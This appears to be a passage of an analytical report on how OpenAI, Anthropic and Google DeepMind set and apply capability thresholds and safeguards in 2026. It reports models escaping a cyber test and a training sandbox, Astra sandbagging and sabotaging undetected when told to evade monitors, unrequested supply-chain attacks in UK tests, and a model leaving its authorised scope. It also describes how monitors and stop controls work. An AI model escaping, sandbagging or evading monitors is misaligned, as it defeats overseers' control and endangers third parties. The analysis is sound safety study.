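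Outside organisations now have more access to OpenAI. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire began working inside OpenAI in November 2026 to independently evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That work does not obviously include checking how OpenAI uses test results to assign a capability level.

### Astra from August to September 2026

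OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident when it received the Astra results. In July, several of its models had broken out of an internal cyber test and reached the internet. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.

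In response to the 7 August assessment, OpenAI began to introduce isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, including its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts).

On 18 August, OpenAI explained how the monitoring worked. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or piece of a word, and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Many Astra training and evaluation jobs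 were still on hold at that point because they did not meet the new requirements.

OpenAI allowed Astra work to continue wherever it met the new controls, and it is debatable whether this followed version 2's rule on halting development. One could argue that the rule did not yet apply because OpenAI had not rated Astra Critical, or that the new controls were the Critical standard the rule requires. But OpenAI had not published such a standard in advance, so outsiders had nothing to compare the controls with. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating.

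OpenAI based that rating on benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than Sol and used far less text. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

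The expert tests were closer to the definition of Critical. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to let an ordinary user gain full control.

These results are serious, but they do not by themselves establish every part of the definition. OpenAI described successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, whereas the definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and to exploits of every severity. Someone had to judge that the model's skill would carry over to other systems. That inference seems reasonable, since finding flaws in very different kinds of software uses many of the same skills. However, OpenAI has not said how many systems would count as "many".

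### What OpenAI released on 3 September

Before release, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other protections include classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, then extended access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The general version helps with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but it refuses to write demonstration exploits. OpenAI initially gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to offer them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The benchmark scores come from that less restricted setting, so they overstate what an ordinary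 customer could get from the model.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies to fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI warned that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. It accepted more of these errors at launch than it wants in the long run.

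In a misalignment test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding security infrastructure that they could try to break into instead. Sol tried to break in in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

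OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that in most of these cases it had instructed the model to hide its behaviour.

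The problem affects both parts of the release decision. Chain-of-thought monitoring is one of the safeguards for a Critical model, and a model that can underperform undetected could receive too low a capability rating. The risk of too low a rating mattered less for Astra in cybersecurity, because it already had the highest rating there, but it could matter more in self-improvement or biology. If OpenAI discovers that a High or Critical model has any ability to undermine its safeguards, version 2 requires OpenAI to make a case for those safeguards that holds up despite that ability.

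OpenAI later qualified its favourable alignment results. The 9 September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the test with the tempting target related to Astra's training. It adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A government test soon provided an example of such a failure. The UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, tested a pre-release version of Astra. It switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and ran the test entirely in simulation. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software or a service that the intended targets depend on. Nobody had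 asked the models to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of their task.

No real organisation was at risk, and the released product's classifiers might have stopped some of the attacks. The 29.2% rate applies to a particular test, not to Astra's behaviour in ordinary tasks.

The comparison with Sol needs some care too, because a completed attack requires both an attempt and the skill to succeed:

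rate of completed attacks = rate of attempts × rate of success per attempt

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol attempted the attack in 35% of runs and succeeded in 18% of those attempts. It would complete the attack in 6.3% of all runs. If Astra attempted it in 36.5% of runs and succeeded in 80% of those attempts, it would complete the attack in 29.2% of all runs. The two models would then leave their assigned task almost equally often, and nearly all of the difference in completed attacks would come from skill. The real split between attempt rate and skill could be quite different.

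Even so, Astra must have attempted the attack in at least 29.2% of runs, since it completed the attack in that many. In OpenAI's test it made no attempts. The results do not contradict each other, because the scenarios differed and the models may not have been identical versions. But they do show that the lack of attempts in OpenAI's test was not evidence that Astra was generally unwilling to attack systems outside the task. Astra would have ranked as safer than Sol under a release rule based on OpenAI's test alone, but as more dangerous under one based on the Institute's completion rate.

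### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October because of an alignment problem. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope that users had authorised.

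The difference was in how the model behaved, so a capability band could not have made this distinction. GPT-6 Astra was already in the highest cyber band when OpenAI released it, and its successor could not have moved higher by getting better at hacking. Under Version 2, OpenAI considers behaviour when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and reliable instruction-following is listed as one possible argument that a model is safe. Version 2 sets no bands or required scores for behaviour, so OpenAI has even more discretion there than it has over capabilities.

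OpenAI published the system card for the next version, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. It covers evaluations for Critical capability in cybersecurity and biology, and for High capability in self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra is presumably still Critical in cybersecurity, because it succeeds a Critical model and OpenAI presents it as an improvement. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI offered both models in ChatGPT Work and Codex and to developers, at lower cost than before.

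If that presumption is right, Critical models went from exceptional to part of the normal product range in about two and a half months. The rating still determines which safeguards OpenAI needs during development, but it has become a poor guide to whether a particular model will reach the public, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Reviews at each stage

Events that autumn also showed that a review just before release comes too late for some risks. On 20 September, a model that was still in training and that no customer was using gained limited internet access by exploiting a misconfiguration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

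On 18 November, OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal use and external release. These protections combine alignment training, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. The balance among these measures changes as the model gains more access.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation. IT之家 reports that training environments for frontier models have no live internet connection and that several layers of barriers separate them from other systems. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also requires safety cases with evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this delays releases.

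A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team does not need its own switch. The 35 seconds do not include noticing a problem and deciding to act. Under the August procedure, an alert and the staff's response could take up to an hour. The automatic stop avoids that delay, but only for events that the monitors detect.

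Isolation becomes less useful once employees start using the model. They may connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems, because it would otherwise be of little help. IT之家 describes a greater reliance at this stage on alignment and real-time monitoring, especially for attempts to bypass restrictions or send confidential data elsewhere. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that Astra models must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more employees could use them as coding agents.

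External release brings many more users, some of them malicious, so OpenAI must address deliberate misuse as well as misalignment. A model with the same capability level might be acceptable at one stage and not at the next. The stage reviews therefore cover some of what version 2 left open for Critical models, although OpenAI has not turned them into a public list of required scores.

### A proposal for thresholds based on perplexity

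OpenAI has also proposed a different kind of threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for those thresholds.

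Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The usual formula is:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If it gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI considers this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and plans to publish its progress over time.

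A developer can measure perplexity easily and repeatedly during training, long before experts could complete a test like those for Astra. Perplexity also keeps distinguishing between models, while a benchmark stops doing so when they start to score 100%. But it depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so companies would need to agree on both. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it acts, so training a model to use tools or find software flaws could make it much more dangerous without a matching improvement in perplexity.

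The proposal would not replace tests of safeguards. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Astra was both more capable than Sol and harder to monitor, which suggests that this condition could be hard to meet.

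## Anthropic's weapons and research-automation thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to set capability levels that each required a set of safeguards, much as OpenAI does. Since February 2026, it has relied more on written assessments of overall risk. Its policy still has thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2) and one for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, one day after judging that its newest model had not.

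### AI Safety Levels and Claude Opus 4

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

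Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get the ASL-3 safeguards. A summary of Anthropic's *System card* for the model lists the tests behind that decision. Some measured knowledge or general research skill, including questions about bioweapons and LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Others were closer to what an attacker would have to do. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone evade DNA suppliers' order screening, and ran trials to measure how much it helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Experts also red-teamed the model.

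Anthropic could not rule out from these results that Opus 4 gave attackers the kind of help that required ASL-3, so it applied that stricter standard without having established that the model needed it. OpenAI reasoned the same way about ChatGPT agent two months later.

### What version 3 replaced

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It moved the ASLs to an appendix and built the policy around the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving Anthropic's protections, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models as a group.

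A system card covers one new model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must explain how the model affects the previous Risk Report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured as a safety case. The misalignment section argues from a series of numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. The report covers Mythos 5, which customers could use, and a newer model, codenamed Model 2, which was not available to them.

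The most disputed change was that Anthropic no longer promises to pause development when it lacks adequate safeguards and has no significant lead over its competitors. Suppose a new model becomes dangerous before Anthropic has the security to protect it. Version 2.2 would have required the company to wait until the security was ready, but version 3 would let it continue if a rival were close behind.

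The case for the change is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep, although whether the change helps will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises to make important decisions. His objection is hard to answer, because a promise to pause has little value unless it holds when pausing would hurt the company.

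Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. It describes the April changes in version 3.1 as minor. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 reworded CB-2 in May, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

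The roadmap contains targets that Anthropic can miss without breaking a promise. One, listed in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme together. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. In October 2026, it declared the goal complete based on its own comparison of an automated red-teaming system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers.

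### CB-1 and CB-2

CB-1 covers known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same online summary, a model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-1 is close to the old ASL-3 threshold and to OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

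CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team of attackers that includes trained scientists but lacks the few people in the world with the most specialised skills. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace those people throughout the development of a novel weapon.

To test for the CB-1 threshold, researchers can give a model to novices and see how far they get. Tests for the CB-2 threshold have to use experts, who may already be able to do much of the work without help, so researchers must find out whether the model supplies expertise the experts lack.

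CB-1 no longer separates Anthropic's strongest models from each other. In April 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, and it has treated later models such as Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 models. It judges that none of these models has reached CB-2, but in June it said this was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic can assess a less capable model by comparing it with a stronger one. If the stronger model is below CB-2, the weaker one presumably is too. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance beyond its best existing model. This comparison doesn't work for a new Mythos model, because it is usually the strongest Claude so far.

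### The evidence on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Before the release, it had experts work with the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios, involving either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. The scenarios were presumably harmless stand-ins for weapons work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. The last column of the table shows which direction each result points.

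| What the trial measured | Result | CB-2 reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to reproduce the work without the model, as estimated by graders | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Points to yes |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) | Points to yes |
| Feasibility of the teams' reports | None above 3 out of 10 | Points to no |
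| Quality of the model's judgement | Cited papers of little relevance and overrated small variations as new | Points to no |

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the experts did 15 days' work in two days. But the graders did not think the plans were very feasible, and a team gains little by producing an unworkable plan quickly. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at recognising what was new or which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist would be expected to know both, so the model was not a substitute for one.

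Feasibility therefore seems to have worked like a gate, although Anthropic did not describe it as one. Averaging the scores would have been misleading. A hypothetical report that scored 8 for detail, 7 for novelty and 3 for feasibility would average 6 out of 10 and look moderately dangerous even if nobody could carry it out.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but objects that it isn't clear what score would have put it above. A feasibility score of 5 might have been enough, or Anthropic might have wanted an 8 from several teams. Without a cut-off, outsiders can check whether the reasons are sensible but not whether Anthropic would have accepted the opposite result. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' weaknesses.

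The two results in favour of CB-2 are participants' opinions about how they would have managed without the model. People who have just used a helpful tool may underestimate what they could have done with ordinary software. A control group would provide better evidence, but specialists are scarce and their time is expensive.

The same problem affects the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that decision, points out that the decision depended on tests with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR could find was an RNA design task from May. Anthropic has been releasing models every few weeks, and automated tests are cheap enough to repeat for each one, while trials with experts are slow.

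A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. The problem matters most for results that make a model look safer, such as low feasibility scores, because a model could in principle produce them by deliberately underperforming. The expert trial gives no particular sign that Mythos 5.2 did so.

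### Partner access, then one model in two versions

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partner organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was Anthropic's most restrictive release so far, and it had little to do with either weapons threshold. The policy evaluations that Anthropic listed for Opus 4.8 the following month covered chemical and biological weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks. Unlike OpenAI, which has cyber bands, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview at its own discretion.

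The UK AI Security Institute supplied some of the best outside evidence about Mythos Preview's cyber skills. It set up a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later tests.

If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of them to complete the attack three times in ten, and at 98.4% to complete it six times in ten. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of successful attacks. But ten attempts are too few to show that the model improved. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37, so chance could easily explain the difference. It is more important that the model completed the attack at all, since one success is enough to show that it has the ability.

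In June, Anthropic made a successor available to the public by offering it in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were the same model, but Fable had stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos was for vetted users. Anthropic has kept this arrangement, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

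When a Fable 5.2 user asks for help with a penetration test, for example, a classifier blocks the request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. For most biology research tasks, Claude Opus 5 answers. Help Net Security reports that early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

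Fable and Mythos have the same capability rating because they are the same model. Fable is acceptable for the public because of the quality of its classifiers, so a reliable jailbreak would give anyone something close to Mythos. Jailbreaks were also a factor in the suspension of Fable 5. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Mythos 5.2 without verification, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws.

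### The R&D Automation Index

For AI research, Anthropic has a measure of how much of the work AI does and a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. Anthropic introduced the measure in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

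Anthropic collected records of its research work, including Slack messages and other documents, and had its own models rate how much of the work AI had done. The share at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic found no work at AL5 and more than 90% at AL3 or above, so AL3 must have accounted for at least 64%.

The ratings could be too high if a Claude model gives Claude too much credit, or too low if it misses help from AI that nobody mentioned on Slack. The rise would also be exaggerated if the rater was more generous in August than in February. Still, only a very large error could turn a flat trend into an increase from under 1% to 26%. People could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers.

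The index does not measure speed. If the 26% of work led by AI took no time and everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would take 74 days, and research would be only 1.35 times as fast. But if AI merely collaborated on every task and halved the time each one took, research would be twice as fast even though the index would be zero. A rising index makes acceleration more likely, but Anthropic needs other evidence to show how much research has sped up.

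### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's research-automation threshold is reached when AI's contribution causes a sustained doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. At that rate, a company makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic judged separately that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and that it did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model did not cross the threshold, and found its research abilities in line with the existing trend.

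In its system cards, Anthropic also uses as evidence how much faster its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch index rise in one period than in another. If the scores went from rising 10 points a year to rising 17, for example, the pace would have increased by a factor of 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 card, and about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, one of its smaller models.

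Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's own estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

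The slope also includes improvements that had nothing to do with AI. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. One way to apply the guess is:

pace due to AI = 1 + share due to AI × (overall pace − 1)

An overall pace of 1.9 gives a result of 1.72, below the threshold. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give 1.4 and 2.44. The overall pace would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part alone to double the pace. The calculation is rough because 1.9 is a one-year average and AI's contribution grew during that year.

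The answer also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Ho and colleagues had found that progress across the field nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. Compared with the years before April 2024, Anthropic's current pace would be well over twice as fast, regardless of how much of it is due to AI.

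Anthropic's staff report much larger gains for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls and interviews in which users of the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, about double what they had reported for Mythos 5. Individual gains of this size are compatible with a twofold speed-up of research as a whole. If AI made half of an engineer's work 12 times faster and didn't speed up the other half, 100 hours of work would still take about 54 hours.

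### Met by the company, but not by its newest model

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The two judgements are compatible because a model can cross an early warning threshold while the catastrophic risk is still low.

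By then, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's statements changed. In an amended prospectus, the company first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a second amendment, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

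Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. If so, the threshold is a poor guide to releases, because Anthropic could decide that it had met the threshold as a company and still conclude in each new model's card that the threshold was not met. Mowshowitz rejects the card's conclusion because of METR's estimate from a few days earlier.

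Part of the difficulty is that the most relevant models are unreleased. The Indian Express reports that METR's work covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Employees can use such models to speed up research months before the public sees a system card for anything as capable. A threshold for research automation therefore needs to apply when a model enters internal use.

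Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement for a threshold that Anthropic applies to itself.

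Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had raised its safety and security standards for training the next generation of models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that this delayed the start of the next model's main training from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and denied that any incident had prompted it.

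### Did Anthropic move the thresholds?

Anthropic rewrote both its CB-2 threshold and its research threshold as its models approached them. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since version 3.3, a model has to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification and denies that it changed the substance.

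The new wording has some merit. Almost any good research tool assists an expert team, so the old wording could have covered models that added little danger. Replacing a scarce specialist is a more definite achievement, and finding such specialists is the obstacle a well-resourced attacker would face.

But the new wording does seem harder to meet. Less than two weeks after the Opus 4.8 card explained the change, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and still placed it below CB-2. Under the old wording, that sentence would have been a strong argument that the model had reached the threshold. The expert trial of Mythos 5.2 raises the same problem, because doing 15 days' work in two is a great deal of assistance even if the model can't replace a specialist.

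The research-automation threshold has changed more. Under version 2 of the policy, the first threshold was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The current one depends on the pace of progress, and Anthropic updated it again before the August Risk Report. Pace is arguably closer to what people fear, since a company could double its rate of progress without fully automating any job. But pace is much harder to measure, and using it leaves Anthropic more room for judgement about baselines and causes.

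The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed the thresholds to avoid reaching them. Developers learn most about a threshold's faults when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections would tend to come at the same time as convenient ones. Anthropic also declared the research threshold met in November, even though it could have relied on its negative judgement of Mythos 5.2. A company could make such changes easier to trust by judging the next model under both the old and new wording and publishing both results.

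Some critics see the rewording as part of a wider retreat. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One is that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop when it cannot give sufficient assurance about risk. Calvin also criticised the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework for having no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively. Both are real restraints, but Anthropic chose them case by case, and Calvin's complaint is about its binding commitments.

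## Numerical cut-offs at Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Anthropic states its thresholds in words and has reworded them as its models approached them. A score fixed in advance should be harder to change. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main capability levels, NVIDIA rates its models from 1 to 5, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, sorts other developers' models into green, yellow and red zones. Each system still relies on judgement, either to set the cut-off or to decide which side of it a model is on, although all three look more exact than Anthropic's.

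### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024 to version 3.1 in April 2026. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm, then sets each CCL at the minimum capabilities the model would need.

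Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a CCL. There are two TCLs so far.

| Field | Type | What the model can do | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | TCL | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant, but not severe, harm | None named |
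| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | CCL | Help the same attackers enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | CCL | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | CCL | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | 2+ |
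| Stealth and situational awareness | TCL | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out its undermining human control | None named |
| Acceleration of AI research | CCL | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | CCL | Fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

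The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which a higher number means stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Level 2+ is Google's own addition, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

None of the definitions contains a number. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI, but it does not specify how much harm counts as severe. A fixed figure would be especially hard to maintain for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that new software flaws keep appearing while developers patch old ones, and that a capability that is advanced today may soon be common.

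A model reaches the level for accelerating AI research only after people have used it to speed up progress, so Google has to rely on an earlier threshold for advance warning.

### How an alert threshold works

Google sets an alert threshold for each CCL. It is meant to flag that a model may reach the CCL before Google next carries out a full assessment. The necessary margin therefore depends on how fast models improve and how often Google tests them. As a rough calculation:

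alert score = score at the CCL − (expected gain per month × months between assessments)

Suppose Google believed that a model reached the cyber CCL when it solved 80% of a set of hacking tasks. If scores rose by four points a month and Google tested every six months, the alert score would be 56%. If progress sped up to six points a month, Google would have to lower the alert score to 44% or test every four months. These numbers are invented, and Google's framework gives no alert scores, but it allows both responses when the safety buffer becomes too small.

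Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs much better, and only if Google thinks the change could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The time between assessments is therefore not fixed, and several small updates could use up part of the margin without a full assessment. Google tries to catch this by checking general benchmarks after each round of post-training, and it may repeat its automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

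Alert thresholds have also become less numerical. In February 2025, Google defined one as a specific threshold on a set of tests called early warning evaluations. Under version 3.1, an alert threshold may also draw on expert opinion and other information. This is sensible if the tests miss something that experts notice, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model has reached the threshold.

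When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but Google makes that judgment itself and has a commercial interest in concluding that it was.

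A model that reaches neither a CCL nor a TCL is acceptable for release under the framework. If a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google must show in a safety case that its safeguards reduce the risk of external release to an acceptable level. Further development and internal use require adequate security for the weights, but no safety case. Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's rule on halting development of a Critical model.

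Google can also treat the extra risk from releasing a model as small if another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI has a comparable clause but must announce publicly when it uses the clause, whereas Google treats the comparison with rival models as an ordinary part of its risk assessment.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro, past the alert but below the level

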